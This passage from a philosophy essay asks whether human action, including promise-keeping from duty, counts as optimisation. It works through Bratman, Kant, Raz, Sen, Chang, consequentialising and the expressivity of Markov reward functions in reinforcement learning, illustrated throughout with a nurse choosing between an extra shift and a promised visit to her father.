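A person who has decided to do something has an intention. Davidson at first thought that acting with an intention required only the right desire and belief, and that intending to do something later would be easy to explain in the same terms. He eventually found that explaining intentions for the future was the hardest part of the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers of action now widely think intentions are a separate kind of state from desires and beliefs.

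Michael Bratman developed this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For Bratman, an intention settles the question of what to do. Once the nurse has decided on Monday to see her father on Thursday, she stops weighing up whether to go and starts thinking about how to get there. If her manager then offers her Thursday's shift, she can say that she is busy without comparing the shift with the visit. She could reconsider, and probably would for ten times her usual pay, but a person who reconsidered every decision whenever something new came up would get very little done.

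*The Will*, by Carruthers, gives three psychological reasons why people tend not to reconsider their intentions. Noticing that an option would interfere with an existing goal feels bad, which discourages a person from considering it further. Attention to one plan also suppresses competing thoughts and movements. Finally, many people value being steadfast, so the thought of sticking to a plan can be attractive.

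*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. In some experiments, people make a first choice that affects which options they will get next. Their first choices depend on how likely each later option is and how good it would be, which suggests that they simulate the consequences before choosing. If planning is this kind of simulation, people think about ends and means together and can plan before they form an intention. This is surely right about many decisions, since the nurse could hardly decide to visit without considering whether there was a bus. But the experiments give little reason to doubt that a decision can end deliberation, because participants who have to choose again on every trial have no standing plan to keep to.

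*Beyond Deliberation*, also a 2026 conference abstract, tries to combine Bratman's theory with Sripada's, in which learned values steer every decision. Intentions exclude incompatible options before the person works out those options' value. Learned values still matter, because memory gradually changes an intention between the times the person thinks about it. For example, someone who intends to get a particular job rules out a similar job elsewhere. Over the months, her intention broadens to having a certain kind of career, and the other job becomes a possibility again without her deliberately reconsidering it.

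If intentions do filter options like this, the nurse is not maximising over everything available to her on Thursday, because she never gives the shift a value. She might still have learned to keep to her plans because doing so generally turns out well. Learning would then have optimised something that her choice on Thursday did not. But such a filter may be hard to find in the brain. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* argues that there are several ways to match intentions to the processes in current models of decision-making.

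### Felt desires and goals

In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Peter Carruthers says that common sense rightly distinguishes intentions and goals from desires. But he thinks people still use the word "desire" for both felt desires and goals.

Carruthers gives the example of a student whose goal is to study for a test but who feels like playing a video game. Remembering the goal directs her attention to things such as where she left the textbook, which suppresses thoughts of the game. Teenagers get better at sticking to such goals as the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, matures. After a sleepless night, people find it harder to control their emotions. These findings suggest that goals and felt desires depend on partly different systems. Hume might have called the goal a calm desire and the urge to play a violent one, but on Carruthers's account the goal does more than oppose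 the urge, because it also affects what the student thinks about.

If Carruthers is right, the third step of Smith's argument is doubtful. *Pleasure and Desire* claims that a felt desire represents how good something is, and can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. On this view, the only states that the world has to fit are the automatic urge to act that comes with the desire and the intention that results from it. People might still need felt desires to form intentions, but direction of fit would not prove that they do.

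### Adding up strengths

The best reason to think that people who act on desires are also optimising is that desires have strengths. If the nurse's desire for the money has a strength of 5, her desire for her father's company 3 and her desire to keep her promise 4, then the desires favouring the visit total 7, against 5 for the money. Hume's picture of impulses pushing in opposite directions suggests a sum like this. The total would play the part of a utility function and would also explain why she chose the visit.

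To predict what the nurse will do, the numbers have to measure how strongly each desire moves her at the time. Hume noticed that a desire's strength can differ greatly from how much good its object would do. A trivial pleasure can produce a stronger desire than a great one, he wrote, much as a one-pound weight in the right position can lift a hundred. Sinhababu holds that vivid images make desires more intense, so the money will probably tempt the nurse more when her manager is standing in front of her with the rota. Davidson used a similar distinction to explain weakness of will. The reason that influences a person most need not be the one she considers best, so adding up how much her reasons influence her can give a different answer from adding up their merits.

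The sum also needs a measure of each desire's strength other than which one the nurse acted on, or it will fit any choice she makes. Sinhababu's other signs of desire, such as how pleased she is when the bus comes, could give a rough measure. Intentions are harder to include if, as Carruthers argues, they have no strength of their own, only the support of a person's values and other plans. Her promise is easier to include, at least on paper. Davidson counted a sense of duty among the pro attitudes, so the promise can be given a number like any other desire.

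## The view that moral action is not optimisation

If we give the nurse's promise a number, we treat it as one more motive to be weighed against the others. Several philosophers think this misrepresents duty. They hold that a promise can settle what she does without being weighed against the money, and that she can keep it without first wanting what keeping it will bring about.

### Acting from duty

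Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of this view in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a shopkeeper who does what duty requires by not overcharging inexperienced customers, but perhaps only because honesty is good for business. Kant contrasts him with a man whose own troubles have left him with no sympathy for anyone. This man still helps people because he ought to, and so acts *from* duty. For Kant, the moral worth of what he does lies in the principle he acts on, not in the result he hopes for.

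Kant tests a principle by asking whether a person could will that everyone acted on it. Suppose the nurse considers breaking her promises whenever someone offers her double pay. If everyone did that, promises would assure people of very little, and hers would have been no use to her father. The principle fails the test, however high the pay. Kant admitted that we can never be certain from experience that someone acted from duty alone, since they may have had a hidden selfish motive. He describes what a motive of duty would be like, but gives little evidence that people have one.

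Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can produce a desire. He accepts that anyone who acts on purpose wants something, but he distinguishes desires that come over us, such as hunger, from those we form because we see a reason to act. For example, someone who isn't hungry packs a lunch because she knows she will be hungry later. Nagel thinks other people's interests can move us in a similar way once we recognise that each of us is only one person among others. The nurse would then want to visit because she sees that her father is relying on her, and we would need no earlier desire to explain why she wants to.

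T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) adds that desires in the everyday sense are often poor guides to reasons. For example, a man may keep thinking about buying a new computer while judging that his old one is good enough. On Scanlon's view, the nurse has a reason to visit her father, even on evenings when she dreads it, because she assured him she would, he wanted that assurance, and he has not released her from it.

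The best evidence for this view is that motivation tends to follow judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes someone who thinks she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger, and feels moved to keep it. If she changes her mind, she will ordinarily feel moved to help the stranger instead. Followers of Hume can again explain this by a general desire to do what is right. They also point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief when only one feels inclined to. Their opponents answer that the other person must have a competing motive, or that the two must differ in some other belief. Both sides can therefore explain the ordinary cases.

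Even if Nagel and Scanlon are right about where the nurse's motive comes from, the motive could still have a strength, and she could weigh it against the money. We would need a different argument to show that she doesn't weigh it.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some reasons are exclusionary, meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. An expensive school would prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. His promise requires him to leave the book out of this decision, even though it matters to him as much as before. Similarly, the nurse's promise may be both a reason to visit her father and a reason to disregard the extra pay.

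Exclusion may sound like a way of saying that the promise has a very large weight, but it can produce different choices. Suppose the nurse would choose as follows:

1. On an evening when she has promised nothing, she would leave her feverish son with a babysitter to work a shift that pays £1,000.
2. She would cancel a promised visit to her father to stay with her son.
3. She would not cancel a promised visit to work the £1,000 shift.

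Fixed weights cannot produce this pattern, because the shift would have to outweigh caring for her son, caring for her son would have to outweigh the visit, and the visit would have to outweigh the shift. Subtracting a fixed penalty for breaking a promise does not help, because the penalty would apply equally whether she cancelled for her son or for the shift. Exclusion explains the pattern because the promise requires her to disregard pay but not illness in the family.

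A defender of weighing can describe the outcomes in more detail, as with circular preferences, and give a much lower number to a shift that breaks a promise. Pettit's rule allows this because the nurse cares about the difference. But the promise then reduces how much the money counts, which is close to what Raz proposed.

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, explains why a person might accept such limits. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that obligations come from practical identities, which are descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. If the nurse values herself as a daughter whose word is good, she may find it unthinkable to sell the evening. If she were maximising how good a daughter she is, she should break this promise if that would somehow enable her to keep three others, but someone who thinks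 of herself as reliable might still refuse. Korsgaard also says that people themselves can tell us what to do and make us do it. According to the encyclopedia's entry, most philosophers find this idea elusive, but it captures how the nurse might feel that she owes the visit to her father and not to an ideal of herself.

### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument about economics. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that Sen distinguished commitment from both narrow self-interest and sympathy. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen used the example of torture. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick, and from commitment if it does not make you feel any worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it.

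Suppose the nurse's welfare would be 7 if she worked the shift and 5 if she visited her father. If his disappointment would upset her enough to lower the value of the shift to 4, visiting is best for her, and sympathy is enough to explain why she goes. If his disappointment would lower it only to 6 and she still goes, she is choosing the option that gives her less welfare. This second case is an example of commitment, which in Sen's words "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". He also allowed that a committed choice may happen to be best for the chooser, as long as that is not why she makes it.

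Sen called actions based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense. This goes too far, because a nurse who visits her father may feel better afterwards without having gone for that reason.

Another of Sen's examples concerns two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," he says, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. This is a good reply if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was fair, and that he expected the other boy to be fair too. According to Mark Peacock, who discusses Sen's account of norms, the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that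 the example demonstrates commitment.

Sen concluded that economists use a single preference ranking for too many purposes. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he objects to using the same ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks should be done, and describe what she actually chooses. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

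This is a strong objection to identifying utility with welfare, but a weaker one to the claim that people maximise something. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes a committed person as bringing about an outcome that she does not subjectively prefer. Hausman would say that she does prefer it, all things considered, although it is worse for her. Sen's later position is harder to reconcile with the claim that people maximise something. In *Conclusion*, Peacock explains that Sen came to reject the idea that some goal, whether her own welfare or somebody else's, must underlie all of a person's choices. People who follow a moral rule may act *as if* they had a certain ranking without having it.

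### Goods with no common measure

To weigh things, the nurse must also be able to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes incommensurable things, which have no common unit of measurement, from incomparable things, where we cannot say how one compares with the other. Incommensurable things can still be comparable, since we might know that a visit is better than a shift without being able to say by how much.

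Raz thought that some goods depend on people refusing to put a price on them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he observes that many people who would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month still accept jobs that take them away for as long. They aren't necessarily being inconsistent, because refusing to trade companionship for money may be part of being a companion. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value goods in different ways, such as by loving, respecting or using them. The nurse loves her father and uses money, and on Anderson's view she can know how to treat each without first working out an exchange rate between them.

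These examples show that people resist certain comparisons, but not that the comparisons are impossible. The small-improvement argument aims to show that some are. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, imagines someone choosing between becoming an investment banker and becoming a graphic artist. We can fill in the details so that neither job seems better to her. The bank then offers another $500 a month. If a utility function represents her preferences, we can reason as follows:

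1. She prefers neither job, so *u*(bank) = *u*(art).
2. She prefers the bank job with the extra money to the bank job without it, so *u*(bank + $500) > *u*(bank).
3. Therefore *u*(bank + $500) > *u*(art), and she must now prefer the bank.

But she may well be as undecided as before. If so, she was not indifferent between the jobs, because if she had been, any improvement to one would have made her prefer it. Nor did she prefer either one, so her preferences violate completeness, and no utility function represents them.

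A possible reply is that one job is better for her and she can't tell which. This is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how twenty years in a bank will turn out. It is less plausible for an example in *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002), in which someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and likes neither more. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would be better than the first, but the taster would not like it more than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own tastes she could be missing.

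The philosopher John Broome suggests that such cases are vague. Just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that the bank job is better. The person's preferences would then be vague rather than definitely incomplete.

Chang thinks instead that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they do not seem equal, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not clearly beat Mozart. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small step in the series can never make two comparable artists incomparable,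 Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

This resembles the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the heap argument relies on the vagueness of "heap". The objection seems right, but it affects only her argument for parity. The small-improvement argument still raises a problem for utility functions, whether we describe the unsettled cases as vague, incomparable or on a par.

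A defender of optimisation could make the weaker claim that people choose an option that no other option beats. Both jobs meet this condition, so the claim is consistent with either choice but does not explain the one the person makes.

### Turning duty into a ranking

A more ambitious reply is that even a strict duty can be rewritten as something to maximise. Philosophers developed this technique, called consequentialising, for theories about which actions are right. Consequentialism holds that an action is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. James Dreier consequentialises a rule against breaking promises by counting a broken promise as a bad outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible moral theory can be translated into a consequentialist one. If he is right, we could also represent a person who always does her duty as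 maximising according to the translated theory's ranking of outcomes.

The rule "do not lie, even to prevent two lies by others" seems hard to translate. If every lie is equally bad, telling one to prevent two makes things better. But we can let the ranking depend on who is choosing and when. For each person at each moment, let

score = −3 × (lies she tells now) − 1 × (all other lies).

The table compares this score with two simpler ones in two cases. In the first case, the nurse can prevent two colleagues from lying if she tells a lie herself. In the second, she knows she will give in to temptation and lie twice tomorrow unless she lies now.

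| Outcome | Every lie counts 1 | Her own lies count 3 | Only her own lies now count 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lies now and her colleagues don't lie | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| She refuses and her colleagues lie twice | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| She lies now and doesn't lie tomorrow | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| She refuses and lies twice tomorrow | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Under the first score, she should lie in both cases. Under the second, she should not lie to keep her colleagues honest, but she should lie now to keep herself honest tomorrow. She should refuse in both cases only under the third, which would still allow her to lie to prevent four lies. To ban lying absolutely, we can rank outcomes first by how many lies she tells now and count other lies only to break ties.

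Philosophers disagree about whether a moral ban should apply to each moment separately. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, describes Raskolnikov, who can stop himself from committing several murders in the next few days only by killing one innocent person now. Some think he should at least minimise his own killings. Others ask why preventing his own murders should justify killing someone if preventing murders by someone else would not.

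Hammerton also points out that an outcome can be worse *relative to* someone without being worse *for* her. The nurse might benefit from the lie and still rank it last, so this ranking does not make her selfish. But the ranking changes with time. If she refuses to lie today and lies twice tomorrow, then by tomorrow's ranking it would have been better to lie today. The same formula produces conflicting rankings at different times, so it does not give her one quantity to increase over her life.

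### Brown's proof

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that some moral theories cannot be translated. Brown takes consequentialism to mean that one complete ranking of outcomes determines what is right for everybody. A theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality: if different people face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for all of them.
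2. No moral dilemmas: in every situation, at least one option is right.
3. Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, *y* is never right in any situation where *x* is available.

Any theory with such a ranking clearly meets the conditions. To prove the reverse, Brown constructs the ranking from choices between pairs, counting *y* as at least as good as *x* whenever *y* is right in a choice between the two. The difficult step is to show that this ranking is transitive.

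Suppose "at least as good as" is not transitive, so that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then *z* is wrong in a choice between *x* and *z*, so *x* must be right. By dominance, *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were right among the three, *z* would have to be wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, but we assumed that *z* is right in that choice. So *y* is wrong too. By the same reasoning, *x* is wrong. Every option is then wrong, which the second condition rules out.

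The rule against lying breaks the first condition. The nurse should choose the outcome in which her colleagues lie over the one in which she does, but a colleague facing the same two outcomes should choose the one in which the nurse lies. If each person can have their own ranking, Brown shows that many such rankings will always work equally well, because no choice compares an outcome for the nurse with an outcome for her colleague. He concludes that there is then no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. This matters less for motivation, since utility functions don't allow comparisons between people anyway.

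Theories that allow dilemmas break the second condition. If the nurse has promised the same evening to two people and breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever she does is wrong. Dreier dismisses such theories as implausible, while Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking in which every option has a better alternative. As an account of the nurse's motives, such a ranking would explain why she feels guilty whatever she does, but not which promise she keeps.

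The third condition is the most serious problem for descriptive optimisation. Brown imagines a theory on which an action is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best available option.

| | Well-being from each option | Least that is acceptable | Right options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| Second situation | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

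When the option worth 100 is also available, choosing the option worth 80 is wrong in the first situation and right in the second. No fixed ranking gives both results, because the standard for a right choice depends on the best option available. If the standard were fixed, like the nurse's score of 70 for a flat, we could count every option above it as equally good. A theorist could let the ranking change with the options, but a theory that allows this without restriction could fit any choice.

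### Does the ranking explain the duty?

Even if we can translate the rules people actually follow, S. Andrew Schroeder objects in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that the translation shows what a person should do but not why. We gave the nurse's own lies a weight of 3 because the rule forbids her to lie even to prevent two lies. If she had been willing to lie to prevent two lies but not one, we would have picked a smaller number. Since we chose the weight to fit the rule, the weight cannot explain why she follows it.

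The same translation works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* points out that we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an action respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. So if translation proves that people who do their duty are really optimising, it also proves that people who maximise pleasure are really showing respect. Dreier accepts something like this and compares the two versions to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. That is reasonable if all that matters is which actions are right, but two people who perform the same actions can have different motives.

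Portmore wants the ranking to explain more than this. He starts from what a person ought to prefer and argues that her duties depend on it. The nurse has a special responsibility for what she herself does, so she ought to prefer her colleagues' lies to her own. Critics reply that this preference is self-indulgent, as if she cared more about her own innocence than about the person she would deceive. Portmore's *A Kantsequentialist Approach* derives the ranking from a Kantian theory of value, so the ranking could rest on the respect she owes that person.

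Portmore's approach at least lets us check the ranking against something other than the choice. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a parent who may have a duty to turn her daughter in to the police. Suppose she does so while wishing she were doing the opposite. Turning her daughter in ranks highest if we base the ranking on her action and lowest if we base it on her wishes. We could call the first ranking her preference, but she acted out of a sense of duty.

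## When reward, preference and goal are mathematically the same

Philosophers who consequentialise a duty rank whole outcomes. The reward hypothesis is more demanding, because it requires a number for every step, and their totals have to produce the right ranking. Richard Sutton meant it to cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If it holds for people, we can write the nurse's enjoyment of her father's company, her preference for the visit and her duty to keep her word as a single series of rewards.

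Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved under what conditions such a series exists. They were thinking mostly of artificial learners, but their theorem is about preferences, so it applies to anyone who has them.

### From a ranking to a series of rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ranking of histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each made up of an observation and the action the agent then takes. The ranking also covers lotteries over histories, because the agent rarely knows which history will occur.

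If the ranking satisfies the four axioms of expected utility, every history has a utility *u*. It is then easy to invent rewards, by letting the reward for each step be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward can depend on everything that has happened before. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward *r* makes this formula true:

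*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

Here *t* is a single step, *h* is the history that follows it, and *t*·*h* is the two joined. The reward for the step is *r*(*t*). The number γ(*t*), or gamma, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much *h* counts. A history with no steps has a utility of 0.

Suppose the bus ride to her father's has a reward of −0.5 and a γ of 0.9, and the visit has a reward of 2. The utility of the ride followed by the visit is

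−0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3.

For a longer evening, we start from the last step and apply the formula repeatedly.

Under the fifth axiom, if the nurse prefers one history to another by a certain amount, then putting the same step *t* in front of both multiplies that amount by γ(*t*). Her preference can weaken or disappear, but it can't reverse. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ may also be greater than 1, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, a condition they take from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). Someone's preferences are memoryless if no step changes how she ranks what might come after it.

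The formula follows from the axiom in two lines. We compare a history *h* with the history that has no steps, and put *t* in front of both:

*u*(*t*·*h*) − *u*(*t*) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(*h*) − 0)

If we then call *u*(*t*) the reward for *t* and move it to the other side, we have the formula.

### The promise in numbers

Suppose that on an evening when she has promised nothing, the nurse would rather work. The shift has a utility of 3 and the visit 2. Now let *p* be the step of promising her father a visit. According to the formula,

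*u*(*p*·shift) = *r*(*p*) + 3γ(*p*)

*u*(*p*·visit) = *r*(*p*) + 2γ(*p*).

The first is larger by γ(*p*), which can't be negative, so after the promise the shift still comes out ahead or ties. Changing the reward for making the promise doesn't help, because that reward appears in both lines. If the nurse works on free evenings but keeps her promises, her preferences break the fifth axiom.

We can check this without any utilities. If γ is 1, the axiom says she must be indifferent between two coin tosses:

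1. Heads, she makes the promise and works the shift. Tails, she visits without having promised.
2. Heads, she makes the promise and visits. Tails, she works without having promised.

But she prefers the second toss, which gives her a better evening whichever way the coin lands. Her preference seems sensible, and it is compatible with the other four axioms.

The usual fix is to include in her observations whether she has a promise outstanding. Working with a promise outstanding is then a different step from working on a free evening, so it can have its own reward, say −1. In the table, making the promise has a reward of 0 and a γ of 1.

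| Evening | Utility if rewards ignore the promise | Utility if she observes the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, no promise | 3 | 3 |
| Visit, no promise | 2 | 2 |
| Promise, then shift | 3 | −1 |
| Promise, then visit | 2 | 2 |

The last column gives the right order in both situations. Theorists similarly remove circular preferences by describing outcomes in more detail, but here we add the detail to the nurse's situation. Nothing on the ward shows that she has made a promise, so she can "observe" it only by remembering it.

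Because the axioms require a ranking of all sequences of steps, the repair means she must also rank impossible ones, such as a promise followed immediately by an evening on which she has promised nothing. The formula gives this sequence a utility of 3, but no choice she makes could reveal whether she agrees. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a weaker version of the fifth axiom could suit richer descriptions like this one, but they do not work it out.

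### What the description has to carry

One extra fact will soon not be enough, because the description has to include every past fact that makes a moral difference to her. Her father may release her from the promise, or he may have got it by pretending to be ill. She may have promised the same evening to her brother, or already cancelled twice this month. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations that need their own rewards, so ten such facts could produce 1,024 situations.

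At the extreme, the description contains her whole past, and some reward will always fit her preferences as long as they satisfy the other four axioms. But she will then never be in the same situation twice, so she can't learn from experience what any situation is worth. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar reason for doubting that rewards based on the whole history are reasonable to learn.

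Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least that needs to be remembered about the past. Two pasts can be treated as the same if they have led to the same present circumstances, any given plan would be equally good after either, and this remains true whatever happens next. The nurse can therefore forget whether she promised by phone or in person, unless the difference could matter to her later. Haskell's theory is about consumption over a limited number of periods, where the past matters through factors such as habits and wealth, but the same test would work for promises.

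If the test shows that she can forget most of her past, the repair adds little to what she must remember. But to apply the test, we must already know how she would rank her plans after every possible past, so we can't use it to discover what she cares about. And if we add another remembered fact each time she does something unexpected, no behaviour could count against the claim that she maximises reward.

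### Ends that strain the other axioms

Promises are hard to reconcile with the fifth axiom, but other human ends conflict with the first four. Completeness rules out incomparable goods. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that no reward function can express a goal that leaves happiness and justice incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which Bowling and colleagues do not count as a coherent goal.

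Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that completeness fails for living things in general. Evolution fills different niches with organisms that can't be ranked against each other, since grass is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. But a grasshopper or a person could still have a complete ranking of their own options.

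Independence rules out some goals that include a limit on risk. Suppose a climber wants the best climbing possible, provided that her overall risk of a serious accident is no more than 1%. A hard route is worth 10 to her and has a 2% risk, while an easier route is worth 4 and has a 1% risk. She prefers the easier route because the hard one is over her limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that rain will keep her at home, whichever route she plans. Her overall risk if she plans the hard route falls to 1%, which is within her limit, so she now prefers that route. Independence doesn't allow this switch, because the chance of rain is the same for both routes.

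| Plan | Average value | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard route, if it is dry | 5 | 1% |
| Easier route, if it is dry | 2 | 0.5% |

Both plans are now within her limit, so she prefers the hard route. Adding the same chance of the same wet day to both plans has reversed her ranking, which violates independence. If the morning turns out dry, the risk of the hard route is 2% again and she will want to change her plan. Bowling and colleagues, who give a more abstract example of such a reversal, find this kind of inconsistency over time much harder to defend than a violation of independence alone. A climber could still have such a goal, even if she would do better without it.

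Hamidi and Deacon think that bodily needs often work like the climber's limit. They accept that a theorist could combine hunger, thirst and body temperature into one number. But an animal may be gathering food while keeping its risk within what they call a survival budget, and no single reward can represent that goal. Their argument depends on the limit applying to average risk. If it applies to body temperature itself, we can give overheating a very low reward without violating independence.

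A more ordinary kind of caution violates the fifth axiom instead. Suppose the nurse values her total savings at the square root of their amount in hundreds of pounds, so each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before. She can have £400 for certain or a 50% chance of £900.

| Savings | £400 for certain | 50% chance of £900 | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | √4 = 2 | ½ × √9 = 1.5 | The £400 |
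| £1,600 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | ½ × √25 + ½ × √16 = 4.5 | The gamble |

This is standard expected utility, so it satisfies independence, but the nurse's past earnings affect her current choices. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that when γ is constant and at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the usual formulas for risk aversion applied to an agent's total reward. The problem is easy to fix in the nurse's case, since she can look up her savings. The preferences in the Allais experiment are harder to handle because they violate independence itself.

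Continuity rules out duties that no gain could outweigh. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that if we drop this axiom and keep the first three, a list of numbers can replace a single utility. As with the absolute ban on lying, later numbers on the list matter only when options tie on all the earlier ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of forbidden outcome and any chance of it, however small, is worse than any option without it.

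Suppose breaking a promise is forbidden in this sense. One evening has a 0.1% chance of a broken promise and is otherwise worth 1,000 to the nurse. Another has no such chance and is worth only 1. Their utilities are

risky evening: (−0.001, 999)

safe evening: (0, 1).

The safe evening is better on the first number, so the 999 never counts. Taken literally, this duty would take over her life, since she would have to leave for her father's at noon in case the buses failed. A duty never to break a promise *deliberately* is more plausible. Staying late to finish her notes does not risk a deliberate cancellation, so the second number would still determine most of what she does.

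Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that if preferences are memoryless and later rewards count for less, there is always a best way of acting that depends only on the present situation, as there is with ordinary rewards. So a person with a strict duty can still be optimising, but she optimises a pair of numbers rather than one. They concede that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice.

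### When one number is not enough

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on what we count as the goal. If the goal is a single way of behaving that depends only on the present situation, some reward always expresses it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* constructs one by giving +1 whenever the agent does what that behaviour requires and −1 otherwise. Like the utility function that gives 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, this reward only restates the behaviour. Goals that allow several ways of behaving, or that rank them, are harder to express as a reward.

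Abel and colleagues prove that some such goals fit no Markov reward. We can adapt one of their examples to the nurse. She owes her father one visit this weekend, on either day. Staying away would hurt him, and two visits would tire him out. Let staying at home have a reward of 0, a Saturday visit *a* and a Sunday visit *b*. For one visit to be better than none, *a* and *b* must both be positive. But then

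*a* + *b* > *a* and *a* + *b* > *b*,

so visiting on both days comes out best. If later rewards count for less, the result is the same. The trouble is that the reward for Sunday doesn't depend on what she did on Saturday. Bowling and colleagues trace it to the fifth axiom, and she can solve it by remembering Saturday.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such goals are by randomly choosing which ways of behaving counted as acceptable in small simulated worlds. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the goals had no matching reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable ways of behaving became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so we can infer little about human goals from these proportions, but the results do show that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived puzzles.

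We could also use several rewards, each with a minimum total that the agent has to reach, as Miura (2023) does in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. In the weekend case, one reward adds a point for each visit and must total at least 1. The other subtracts a point for each visit and must total at least −1. Only a single visit meets both minimums. Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable behaviours from the unacceptable ones, as long as none of them involves chance and no acceptable behaviour leads to the same course of events as an unacceptable one.

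The restriction on chance matters because the minimums apply to averages. If the nurse tosses a coin on Friday to decide whether to visit on both days or neither, she averages one visit and meets both requirements, but her father will be either exhausted or neglected. Goals of this kind also have the climber's problem with independence.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. This excludes a common idea of fairness. A mother of two may want the child who has had fewer treats to have as many as possible. With equal weights, ten treats for one child score the same as five for each, and with unequal weights, giving all ten to the child with the larger weight scores highest, so to be fair she has to remember whose turn it is.

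Some people also care about what they *could* do. The nurse may want to live somewhere from which she could always reach her father within an hour, even in weeks when she doesn't visit. Skalse and Abate call goals like this modal. For any one bus timetable, we can work out which flats qualify and reward her for living in them, but those rewards may be wrong if the timetable changes. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a truly modal goal in every environment.

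A person's character is even harder to capture with rewards. Suppose two nurses both keep their promises, but one would have broken a promise for £10,000. Nobody ever offers either of them that much, so their histories are the same and earn the same rewards. Yet each may care which kind of nurse she is. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two ways of behaving differ only in a situation that never arises. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases before stating their axioms, by assuming that an agent's preferences between ways of behaving depend only on the histories they produce. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but a person who wants to be true to her word cares partly about how she would respond to offers that nobody makes.

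Stating a goal as a condition that a person either meets or fails, such as "exactly one visit this weekend", avoids some of these problems. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with conditions written in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must happen and when. The logic can express a pattern much like the weekend's, which a Markov reward can't. But when no chance is involved, the logic can only sort behaviour into passes and failures, so it can't rank three options from best to worst, as a reward easily can. A goal in this sense and a reward can therefore each express things that the other can't.

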